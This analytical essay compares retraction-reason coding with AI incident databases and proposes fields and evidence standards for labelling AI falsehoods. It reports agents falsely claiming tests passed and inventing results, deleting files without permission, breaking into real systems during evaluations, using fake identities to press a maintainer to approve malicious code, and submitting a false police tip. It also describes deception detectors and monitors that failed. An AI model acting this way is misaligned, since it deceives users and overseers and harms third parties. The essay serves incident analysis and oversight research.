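The Retraction Watch database gives researchers a shared set of codes for retraction reasons, but they still have to decide which ones count as misconduct. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) treats reasons containing the word "unreliable" as error. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* treats unreliable data or results as misconduct, and found misconduct in 63.0% of 181 papers. Classifying the 19 papers with unreliable data or results as error instead could lower that share to about 52%.

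Image manipulation is also hard to classify. In *Correcting the literature*, a study of 123 retractions, fraud accounted for 26% of cases, but only 9% when image manipulation was excluded. Image manipulation isn't always meant to deceive, so neither percentage is clearly right.

Entries with several reasons need a further rule for classifying them. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of three reasons per paper and counts an article as misconduct if at least one of them qualifies. By that rule, 75.3% of 381 articles involved misconduct and 14.9% had data errors without misconduct. Because one qualifying reason is enough, regardless of how many errors are also listed, the misconduct share tends to rise as coders record more reasons per article.

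Oppenlaender's study is much larger, covering 46,087 retractions by ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026, but it can't show how many involved fraud. To compare publishers, Oppenlaender merged related codes into broader categories. The "Data" category combines errors, fabrication, general concerns and missing originals, so it doesn't distinguish fabrication from error.

Oppenlaender's study is more useful as a warning about missing information. Of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, a professional society for engineers, 9,526 have the code for a notice with little or no information, but the study places 44% of IEEE's retractions under "Misconduct". That category includes Breach of Policy by Author, a code Retraction Watch uses when a notice reveals only that an author broke a policy, or when no other code fits the breach. When Oppenlaender tried moving this code and several others to different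 categories, the share of IEEE's retractions in one category changed by 43 percentage points. Nearly all of the IEEE retractions counted as misconduct were therefore probably for unspecified breaches of policy.

Oppenlaender describes the results as largely stable under different groupings. For most publishers they were stable under the two milder alternatives, but the grouping that moved breach of policy changed at least one category by more than ten points at seven of the ten publishers.

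### Checking the codes with authors

A direct test of the codes would be to have two people code the same notices separately and measure how often they agree. Retraction Watch does not publish a measure of agreement alongside its definitions. Kovacs and colleagues came closest to such a test when they asked authors whether the recorded reason was right.

Researchers selected 5,816 retracted papers whose reason codes pointed to mistakes in handling data, and their survey emails reached 5,244 addresses. Only 246 people began the survey, and 217 gave usable responses. Of those 217, 120 said that a data-management error had not caused their retraction.

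The 55% figure can't be read as the coders' error rate, because the team deliberately included borderline codes. Some authors may not have known what counted as a data-management error, and others may have disagreed with the journal's reasons. Vague notices could also have misled the coders. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a code as an established cause.

The other 97 respondents supplied details that notices rarely contain. Their most common errors were incorrect processing or analysis (16 cases) and wrongly coded data (12). They most often blamed inattention (13), technical problems (12) and miscommunication (11). Some described co-author disputes or colleagues on long medical leave.

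Authors know best how their errors happened, but they have a motive to describe fraud as inattention, and those who committed fraud may have been less likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of how honest errors happen than of how many retractions they cause.

Nearly half of the 97 said the retraction had caused them extreme stress. One respondent now tells students never to admit an error.

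### Other ways to sort retractions

In *Taxonomy of Retraction Reasons*, McIntosh and Hudson Vitale (2024) proposed sorting the codes into groups that would help readers judge how far to trust a retracted paper and its authors. *Retraction Taxonomy v2.0* (McIntosh, Hudson Vitale and Weber-Boer, July 2025) has five groups: flawed research, serious alterations, author integrity, system-level problems and supplemental information. System-level problems include publishers' mistakes and legal disputes. Supplemental information covers codes that do not bear on trust, such as those describing the retraction notice.

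The groups are easier to use than 111 codes, but they add assumptions about intent. According to the earlier poster, *A Taxonomy of Retraction Reasons*, the alterations group implies that at least one author meant to alter the research, while flawed research on its own suggests no deliberate wrongdoing. The poster attributes 66% of retractions to alterations or author integrity and 7.3% solely to flawed research. Placing the code Manipulation of Data in the alterations group would add an intention that the code's definition does not include. A paper can also appear under flawed research alone because nobody investigated it.

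Daniele Fanelli, John Ioannidis and Steven Goodman suggested changing the notices instead. EASE's *A new taxonomy of retractions and corrections* (2018) describes their set of formats for amending papers, five of them new, each for a different problem. Fanelli would let authors sign a "self-retraction" to show they had withdrawn a paper because of an honest error.

A dishonest author might try to use a self-retraction to hide fraud. Fanelli replied in Retraction Watch's *The retraction process needs work. Is there a better way?* (2018) that the whole team would have to collude, or the fabricator would have to lie to them. A long series of self-retractions would look suspicious, and the paper would stay available, so a journal could change the label if misconduct was discovered. This is a reasonable answer, but a fabricator who has deceived co-authors once could probably do so again. A self-retraction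 is good evidence that the authors acted together to correct the record, but weaker evidence that the error was honest.

### What COPE asks of notices

Coders need informative retraction notices, and COPE's guidance affects what journals put in them. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) advised editors to consider retracting a paper when they had "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable", for example because of a major error such as a miscalculation.

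The 2025 version names more forms of dishonesty. According to Retraction Watch, it recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation", including deception, fraud, fictitious authors and undisclosed use of AI. It also recommends retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper, so a journal could retract a paper for that reason without establishing whether its data were false.

COPE wants retraction notices to be free to read and to mention outside investigations where relevant. When a publisher retracts a large batch after discovering organised manipulation, each notice should state that the paper belongs to the affected group. Readers then know that the evidence concerns the batch and may not include a separate finding about each author. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, acknowledged that mass retractions sometimes include authors who took no part in the fraud. COPE recommends that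 editors offer to have such papers reviewed again before publishing the notices.

Journals do not have to follow this advice. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* recommends it as help for editors, particularly with older articles whose original data may no longer exist. Coders can use the advice to judge whether a notice is incomplete, but they still have to work with whatever the journal publishes.

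### Lessons for incident databases

The most useful codes describe a defect that people can agree on even if they disagree about its cause. If an AI agent announces success after three tests failed, "the report differs from the tool log" describes the defect neutrally, while "the agent lied about the tests" adds a conclusion about what the model represented as true. If the database stores the observation and the conclusion separately, an investigator can later reject the conclusion without deleting the observation.

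Each finding also needs its own source. A Retraction Watch entry might list an error, a falsified image, an ORI investigation and a journal investigation without showing who found what. An AI incident record could avoid this by stating who made each finding or allegation and on what evidence. For example, it might show that the deployer confirmed from the tool log that the model's report was false, but that only the user alleged the model knew this. The record should also list investigations separately from their conclusions, so that an unfounded allegation does not look like a finding.

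A code for missing information lets readers calculate how uncertain a figure is. Grieneisen and Zhang calculated that 20% of retractions involved research misconduct, leaving out the 601 notices that gave no reason. Including those notices would put the share between 17%, if none of them involved misconduct, and 31%, if all of them did. An incident database should also record why information is missing, so that readers can distinguish a company that refused to release a log from one that nobody asked for it.

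Databases also have to update their records. The data Oppenlaender downloaded included 98 reinstatements, in which a publisher had reversed a retraction, and 86 of these were at Elsevier. Retraction Watch reviews its entries to keep them current and dates each change to its codes. In January 2021, it added a code for duplication caused by a journal's mistake and revised existing entries to separate these cases from those in which authors had submitted the same paper twice.

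Renaming codes can disrupt later research. Oppenlaender's list of codes to merge includes "Fake Peer Review", but Retraction Watch had dropped that name two months before the download, so the renamed code, "Compromised Peer Review", was left out of the category meant for it. A permanent number for each code would let researchers match old and new names, and a dated history of each entry would show which label a study had used.

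## What AI incident databases record now

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, describe events they did not investigate, as do the staff who code retractions. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors work mainly from news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. They define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so editors can record an event before anyone has proved its cause.

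Editors cannot obtain some facts, such as the configuration of a company's model. Other facts are unavailable to anyone because the system logged too little or someone destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reporting.

Research groups add their own sets of fields, called taxonomies, to the database's entries. The software-testing agent that falsely reports success is a useful case for checking these fields. Suppose that in one version the agent guessed without running the tests. In the other, the tests returned three failures, and later experiments indicate that the agent represented its report as false. A field that separates a guess from a knowing falsehood would have different values for the two versions, and a third value for cases where nobody can tell.

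### Whose intent the fields describe

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, designed one of the older taxonomies. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines a field called "Probable level of intent". Annotators choose "Deliberate or expected" if the system very probably behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected, and "Accident" if the harm very probably came from unexpected behaviour. They choose "Unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory. Of 100 incidents, they marked 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected.

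Both versions of the false test report would normally be accidents, because the people responsible expected a true report. If a company told a sales chatbot to hide a product's faults and it obeyed, the incident would be deliberate, regardless of what the model represented as true.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks drawn from many sources. Its "Intent" field records whether a risk is an expected or unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. The page's example of an intentional risk is an AI system that people programmed to deceive or show bias.

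A separate "Entity" field gives the main cause as AI, human or other. The number of incidents labelled both "AI" and "Intentional" is not a count of lies by models, because it could include any system that harmed people while doing what its owners wanted. The page lists 988 incidents, of which 416 are labelled intentional and only 289 have a human or "other" cause, so at least 127 must be labelled both "AI" and "Intentional".

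Classifying a false statement under the MIT subdomains also means assigning it a cause. "False or misleading information", with 105 incidents, covers systems that "inadvertently" spread falsehoods. "Lack of capability or robustness" has 253 incidents. Deception by a model belongs under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is in the same parent category as "Lack of capability or robustness". That category has 261 incidents, which leaves at most eight for the conflicting-goals subdomain and three others combined. No subdomain covers a confirmed falsehood whose cause is unknown, so a coder has to choose between inadvertence, inability and a conflicting goal.

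| Field | The agent guessed | The agent represented its report as false |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0: probable level of intent | Accident | Accident, unless someone responsible expected it |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional, on most readings | Depends on whose goal the coder considers |
| MIT: risk subdomain | Misleading information or lack of capability | Conflicting goals, if the coder infers one |
| OECD monitor: severity | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

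The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy handles doubt better. Its annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and give their reasoning, according to Paeth and colleagues. Others can later upgrade or downgrade the label. An annotator could record a knowing falsehood as a potential cause and change it to known once someone produced the tool log and test results. However, the taxonomy was designed for technical failures and had been applied to only 188 incidents by 2024.

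### The MIT tracker's automatic classifier

The MIT AI Risk Repository also runs the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. The tracker labels about half of incidents as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The intent in these cases is usually the user's. A fraudster who clones a voice means to deceive, but the voice software has not asserted anything that it internally represents as false.

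The tracker's developers say the classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. They promise an article on this test but give no figures with the claim, so readers cannot tell whether agreement is lower for intent than for a simpler question, such as whether the system was already in use. They also spot-check results to improve the tool, and they warn that errors remain and that users should validate any patterns they find.

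Even if the classifier agreed perfectly with the expert, neither could tell from a news story without a tool log what the agent had received. The tracker's page for individual incidents, also from the MIT AI Risk Repository, rates severity across ten kinds of harm and lists "possible causes identified by the model", which are inferred and may be wrong.

Human annotators also disagree. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation among annotators using a later CSET taxonomy, but did not eliminate it.

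### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that has not caused harm but plausibly could. One entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, covers research from September 2025 on deception in safety tests. Its fields include the industries and people affected, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's task. None records what a model represented as true, although the AI-generated summary says that models "can engage in deliberate deception".

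The monitor's automatic labels for articles about this research are inconsistent. The monitor labelled a TechCrunch article a hazard, but labelled a Yahoo! Finance article with the same headline "complementary information", meaning background. It labelled a MediaNama article an incident, on the grounds that the tests had already demonstrated harm. The labels differ on whether harm occurred, which is easier to judge than whether a model knew its statement was false.

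The OECD has also published a Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents. The European Commission (2025) wants reporting under the EU's AI Act to align with it "wherever possible", so any field missing from the framework could easily be missing from official reports too. Paeth and colleagues note that both the OECD and the AI Act define incidents by the harm they cause.

### California's reporting law

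California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is unusual in making some deceptive conduct reportable. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical settings), changes them or copies them out, and this causes death or injury
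- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring

To fall under the deception category, the conduct must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that lies to a customer about test results would not qualify, because the category covers only deception of the developer.

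A developer has to conclude that a model was deceptive before it reports an incident in this category, but it doesn't have to supply the evidence. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the reporting mechanism must collect the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could include the tool log's contents in its reasons or write only one sentence.

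Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may amend a report when they learn more, but do not have to. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's emergency services office, Cal OES. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated figures every year. These figures will not be detailed enough to verify individual cases in an incident database.

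In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal evaluation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which also covers California, argues that developers cannot confidently judge whether deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI would make observable events reportable, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It would also require developers to preserve evidence for five years and let the state compel them to hand over records. These changes would help investigators more than a longer reporting form would, because a developer would have to keep the logs even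 if its first report was wrong.

On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations, not yet law, that include expanded incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's choices matter elsewhere too, because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

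### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include some software for hiring and policing, to report serious incidents. When the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, it gave August 2026 as the planned start date. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadlines begin once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, and must investigate immediately after reporting. The causal link is between the system and the harm, so a provider can establish it without learning why the system made a false statement.

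Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which include the most advanced models. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies have begun to file such reports. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another filing.

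LawAI explains that the scope of Article 55 is still uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under this definition, a false statement counts only if it leads to one of these results, whether it was a guess or a knowing falsehood. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally.

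### *Scheming in the wild*: from 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents that news-based databases miss. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or contrary to instructions without being both. Their total therefore includes agents that deleted files without permission but did not lie about it.

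The team collected 3,391,950 posts from X dated October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, screened the posts and removed 94.6% of them. The remaining 183,420 are posts the model judged possibly relevant, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

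Claude Opus 4.6 then read each post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. The team kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. To merge duplicates, software grouped similar descriptions, then combined groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days. A review of the groups with three or more posts corrected some mistakes, such as six unrelated deletions by Claude that the software had treated as one event. This left 698 incidents, including an email deletion that accounted for 112 posts.

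| Score | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly a joke, misuse or an ordinary error such as a hallucination | Excluded |
| 2–4 | No evidence, ambiguous evidence, or an innocent explanation that remains plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence that scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility doubtful | 516 |
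| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step or notably covert behaviour | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both covert and contrary to instructions | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The number of incidents depends heavily on the cut-off, because 74% of them scored exactly five. Raising the cut-off to six would leave 182. A score of five could mean a doubtful screenshot of an elaborate deception or a clear record of a trivial one. Separate scores for the quality of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour would avoid this ambiguity.

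The team chose Opus 4.6 from nine language models because its scores on 52 test posts were the closest to the human reviewers' and the most consistent between runs. The team had picked those posts to include every behaviour of interest, but fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored five or more. If Opus wrongly gave such a score to only 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, those mistakes would account for about 367 of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule that out.

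Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, so general growth in discussion doesn't explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in reporting might explain it. Several new agent products appeared during those months.

### What the study can say about lying to users

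The paper reports "numerous examples" of agents deceiving users or other agents, most often about work they had not done. These examples are good evidence that agents make false reports about their own work in ordinary use as well as in experiments, but weaker evidence that the agents knew the reports were false.

The scoring instructions treat ordinary hallucinations as irrelevant unless there is evidence that they were strategic, such as an invention that appeared to serve a goal. They also list "pretending to run commands it hasn't run" as an example of covertness. An agent that guesses that its tests would pass could count as either hallucinating or acting covertly, because almost any false claim of finished work serves the goal of seeming to have finished. The instruction to assume an ordinary error when in doubt helps, but the scorer still has to decide from one post.

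Some posts include a confession. One coding agent reportedly invented results to make a repair look successful, then told the user it did this "so you'd stop being angry". This explanation may not describe what produced the original claim, and the same is true of any account a model later gives of itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a similar warning about reasoning traces that sound like scheming.

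A screenshot can show an agent's success message and the user's later discovery of three failures. This shows that the message was false, but not whether the agent had received information about the failures before writing it. Without the tool log, it would often be impossible to determine the right label. The scoring format records the type of evidence, whether a reasoning trace appears and whether the post shows an ordinary error, which is more than the older databases record.

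Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single incident. They found the more severe harms, such as deleted databases, particularly hard to attribute to scheming, because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. They also cannot estimate how often models scheme, because they do not know how many conversations took place without incident.

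### How incidents get into the data

Journalists favour events that are novel or emotional, or that caused measurable harm. This helps explain why deepfake fraud is so prominent in the MIT tracker, since it has a victim and a loss that a reporter can describe. A false test report that wasted someone's afternoon is unlikely to make the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database included only a small fraction of their incidents, and that entries could take months to appear.

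People who volunteer transcripts report smaller failures, but they choose what to post. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and confidentiality rules stop many developers from sharing their work. Users are also more likely to post dramatic exchanges. Suppose agents make 1,000 false reports of success, 900 of them guesses and 100 knowing falsehoods. If users post 1% of the guesses and 10% of the knowing falsehoods, the collection will contain nine guesses and ten knowing falsehoods. Knowing falsehoods would then make up more than half of the posts but only a tenth of the false reports.

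*Scheming in the wild* excludes ordinary errors, which suits a study of scheming but makes this problem worse for anyone who wants to compare causes. A database of false statements would need to include guesses as well, so that researchers could calculate what share of the false statements were guesses.

Developers can see logs that journalists and users can't, and they could count how many conversations went well. But what they disclose depends on what they look for and what they think the law requires. According to LawAI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages. LawAI also notes that a California developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The Next Web reported that outside researchers discovered the wiki incident before OpenAI's own monitoring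 detected it.

All three sources miss falsehoods that nobody notices. A user who believes a false success report has no reason to post it, and a journalist has nothing to investigate. An agent's obvious mistakes are therefore more likely to enter the data than its convincing lies. The preference for drama has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A developer could estimate how many false success reports go unnoticed by checking a random sample of success reports against their tool logs, including reports that no user had questioned.

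## A proposed record and decision procedure for AI falsehoods

No incident database uses the record format and procedure proposed here, and nobody has tried them on a large set of cases. They are meant to let database maintainers confirm that a model's statement was false without choosing an explanation that the evidence cannot support.

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, compared disclosures about AI agents that had acted against real computer systems without authorisation. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that the disclosures varied in detail and asks what a standard form should look like. It also asks what was in the prompts, because people may have specified the limits badly.

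### Five separate fields

Databases already have fields for the date, the product and the harm. The proposal adds five fields for false statements. The last column shows how a coder (the person who fills in the entry) might describe a software-testing agent that received three failures but reported success.

| Field | What the coder enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the falsehood | Whether the model invented, altered or omitted something, or misled with true statements | Altered result: the tool log shows three failures |
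| Evidence held | Each item and its source, and each missing item and its holder | Transcript and tool log from the deployer; the developer holds the reasoning trace |
| Finding about the model | One of five labels | Undetermined |
| Responsible parties | What the developer, deployer and user each knew and did | The deployer knew of two earlier false reports and added no check |
| Who made each finding | A name and date for every finding or allegation | The deployer confirmed the falsehood; the user alleged a lie |

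Separate fields let a coder complete one while another is still undecided. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal could hold the airline responsible without learning why its chatbot was wrong.

Naming who made a finding is especially important when a company assesses its own model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. IST recounts that in the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute described the behaviour in August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October alongside an independent report. A database entry should keep all three accounts separate because Anthropic has an interest in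 how readers judge its model.

### The questions in order

1. Did the model assert something to someone, and is it false?
2. Is the record of the statement authentic?
3. Was the truth in the model's context, or did the model reliably give it when asked in neutral terms?
4. Did the falsehood, or a series of falsehoods, favour a goal?
5. Did the developer, deployer or user know of the risk, and what did they do about it?

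Whether the model asserted something depends on how the recipient could reasonably understand the text, so fiction that a user asked for does not count as an assertion. A reasoning trace normally has no recipient, so a false sentence there counts only as evidence about an incident.

The coder should check that the transcript is authentic before asking any question about the model, because experiments on a doctored transcript would explain an event that never happened. If the coder can't confirm that the exchange took place, they should mark the entry "unconfirmed" and give it no label, since "undetermined" is for confirmed falsehoods.

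If the context does not contain the truth, the coder needs neutral reruns on the same model version. The coder then classifies the falsehood by whether it served a goal.

In every confirmed case, coders should ask what each party knew. Under the Office of Research Integrity's guidance, an institution that finds honest error need not consider the researcher's state of mind any further. An AI incident is different because it may involve several parties. If a model repeated a wrong date from a company's document, coders need not ask further about what the model knew, but they should still ask about the company, which may have known for months that the document was wrong.

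### Labels and the least evidence for each

| Label | Meaning | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error from bad input | The model relied on false information that it received | The input containing the false information, with nothing in the context that clearly contradicts it |
| Unsupported guess | The model stated something as fact without good grounds | The full context, which does not support the statement, and neutral reruns whose answers scatter |
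| Knowing falsehood | The model asserted something that it represented as false | Correct information in the context, and reruns from just before the statement in which the model reports it correctly; or correct neutral answers that turn false under an identified pressure |
| Purposeful falsehood | A knowing falsehood that served a goal | The evidence for a knowing falsehood, and reruns in which it becomes much rarer once it would no longer serve the goal; or an authentic reasoning trace that states the truth and a plan to hide it |
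| Undetermined | The statement was false, but its cause is unsettled | An authentic record of the statement and proof that it is false |

The first four labels each require a preponderance of the evidence. Every purposeful falsehood is also a knowing one, so a coder who is sure only that the falsehood was knowing can use the broader label. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance of a purposeful falsehood, a 30% chance of a knowing but not purposeful one, and a 30% chance of a guess. The coder enters "knowing falsehood", which is 70% likely. This avoids the difficulty in US research cases, where a finding of recklessness excludes a finding of knowledge.

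Removing a pressure does not always reveal a purpose, as the example of the single-letter answers about viruses suggests. To get evidence of purpose, investigators have to change whether the falsehood would work, for instance by telling the agent that a colleague will rerun the tests.

False claims about actions need a slightly different check. If an agent says it ran tests but the log contains no test command, the investigator can restore the conversation to just before the claim and ask the agent several times whether it has run any tests. If it reliably answers "no", that would be evidence that it knew the claim was false. If the answers vary, the claim was probably a guess.

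Some explanations don't fit the first four labels. A model may give the right date in 19 out of 20 runs, whatever the prompt, and the user may have happened to get the one wrong answer. Or it may give the same wrong date every time, perhaps because of an error in its training text. Both entries should have the label "undetermined" and a note giving the likely explanation and the labels the evidence rules out. If such notes become common, the database should include new labels for slips and for consistent mistakes.

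Even a developer with full access may be unable to determine what a model represented as true. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts had said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environments. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning trace that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed individual tool results to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. Adding clearer evidence of this to the original transcript did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous.

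These results could mean that Mythos 5 represented its statements about a simulation as false. They could also mean that its earlier text had changed how it interpreted each new result, in which case the statements were sincere mistakes. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations only weakly suggested a mismatch between its statements and its internal state. If Mythos 5 had made those statements to a user, the right label on this evidence would be "undetermined".

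### Why a detector score is not enough

A detector that scores statements for deception would be much cheaper than these experiments. Suppose that 2% of the false statements reported to a database are knowing falsehoods. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 false statements, 200 are knowing, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The probability that a flagged statement is a knowing falsehood is therefore

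180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

which is well below a preponderance. If a database labelled every flagged case a knowing falsehood, almost three out of four of those labels would be wrong, even though a reader might reasonably describe the detector as 90% accurate.

The probability that a flagged case is a knowing falsehood depends heavily on how common knowing falsehoods are among the reports. If they made up 10% of reports, the same flag would raise the probability to 67%. With this detector, a flagged case is more likely than not to be a knowing falsehood only if they make up more than about 5.3% of reports. Nobody knows the actual share for any incident database, partly because users are more likely to report dramatic exchanges. If it were 2%, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.8% for a flagged case to be more likely than not a knowing falsehood.

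Using two detectors doesn't fully solve the problem either, because detectors that learned from similar examples will often make the same mistakes. Two flags would raise the 27% to about 87% if the detectors' errors were independent. Shared errors may also cluster in the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested new monitors that check reasoning traces for sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the trace led them to classify the environment as simulated.

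Coders should therefore list a detector score as evidence, together with the detector's error rates on known honest mistakes, but should never base a label on the score alone. The score can strengthen the case for a label that a tool log or a set of reruns already supports.

### Withheld logs

Retraction Watch uses the same code for original data that are no longer available and data that nobody gave to the editors. An AI incident record should separate logs that a company deleted on its normal schedule from logs that it refuses to release, because a withheld log could still settle the matter. The coder should enter who held the log, who asked for it and when, and what reason the holder gave. Neither a deletion nor a refusal is evidence that the model knowingly made a false statement.

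A company may also cite logs that nobody else has seen as proof that a false statement was an innocent mistake. The database should publish that claim, but the claim should not affect the label until someone outside the company has read the logs. An independent evaluator could read them and confirm the relevant lines without publishing trade secrets. The entry would then record who had seen the logs and whether the company had redacted anything.

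On the day they open an entry, database operators should ask for the relevant records to be preserved, before routine deletion removes them. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, according to IST. Database operators can't order this, but they can publish their request and the answer.

### The developer's reply

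The developer, the deployer and any user whom the entry identifies should have 30 days to comment, the same period a researcher has to comment on a draft investigation report. The database can publish a confirmed falsehood as undetermined during that time, but should wait until the period ends before publishing any label that implies knowledge, unless there is an urgent safety reason.

The record should show each reply to a finding next to that finding, with the name of whoever sent it. Retraction Watch has codes for objections by authors and by institutions, and another for authors who never responded to the journal. A database of AI falsehoods could use similar codes, so that readers can tell a disputed finding from one that the developer ignored. An objection should change the label only if it comes with evidence or exposes an error in the reasoning.

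### Agreement between two coders

Two people should code each entry separately, from the same file, before either reads the developer's reply. They should compare the statement with the log before considering a possible motive, because a known motive can make an ordinary error look deliberate. If one coder chooses "purposeful" and the other "knowing", they should record "knowing", since both accept that much. If one chooses "knowing" and the other "guess", they should record "undetermined" and include both opinions.

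The database should publish the rate of agreement in a form that allows for chance. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 cases undetermined and ten as knowing falsehoods. They agree on 85 of the undetermined cases and five of the knowing ones, so they agree 90% of the time. But with so many undetermined cases, chance alone would produce agreement of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The coders agreed on only five of the 15 cases that either labeled "knowing", a poor result for the label that does the most damage if it is wrong. Agreement this low would be a good reason to stop using that label until the instructions improved, although high agreement would not prove the labels correct.

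### Revision

The OECD monitor's entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), shows why a record should keep the history of its labels. The entry, dated September 1, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Eight days after the date on the OECD entry, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", so the misconfiguration, though real, no longer seemed a sufficient explanation.

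A revised entry should keep the old label visible and give the date, the new evidence and the name of the person who made the change. Changes in either direction should meet the same standard of proof. Otherwise, a company could remove a well-supported label just by offering another possible explanation.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

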